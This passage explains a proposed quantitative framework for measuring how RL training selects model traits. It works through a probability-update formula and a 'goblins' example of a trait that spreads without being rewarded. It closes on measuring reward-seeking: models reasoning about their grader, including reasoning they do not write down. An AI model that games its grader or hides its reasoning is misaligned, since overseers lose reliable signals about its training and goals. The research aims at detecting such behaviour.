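Most arguments about which traits training will produce are qualitative. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a quantitative framework called Trait Selection Decomposition and tested it on several training pipelines and models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then address the cause of a bad trait instead of only training against its symptoms.

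The basic idea of a pressure on a trait can be worked out for one prompt from the KL formula given earlier, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R ÷ β) and rescales. Let r be the share of answers that have the trait. If β is large, so that the update is small, then exp(R ÷ β) is about 1 + R ÷ β, and the share changes by approximately

r(1 − r) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) ÷ β.

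If a trait starts at r = 1% and β = 1, a reward difference of 0.2 raises its share by about 0.2 points, to 1.2%. If the trait starts at 50%, the same difference raises its share by 5 points. A trait that never occurs doesn't change, as Turner's example of the robot and the button illustrates.

A trait can become more common in training without being what earns the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are playful and score 1, and the rest are plain and score 0.8. Goblins appear in 2% of the playful answers and in none of the plain ones, and they have no effect on the score. Answers with goblins then average 1 and the others about 0.90, so goblins become about a tenth more common in one update. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without the words would show the same difference whether the grader rewarded goblins or only playfulness. To tell these apart, developers would have to compare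 answers that are equally playful. If the grader rewards playfulness, penalising the word would still leave training to encourage other playful habits.

This calculation treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. Explaining those also requires measuring how much an update on one prompt changes the trait on others. Similar measurements could help to settle the argument about reward-seeking. Developers can count how often a model reasons about its grader, compare the scores of answers with and without such reasoning, and see whether training on programming makes it more common on other tasks. The count would miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down, so they would need to look for that inside the network, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.
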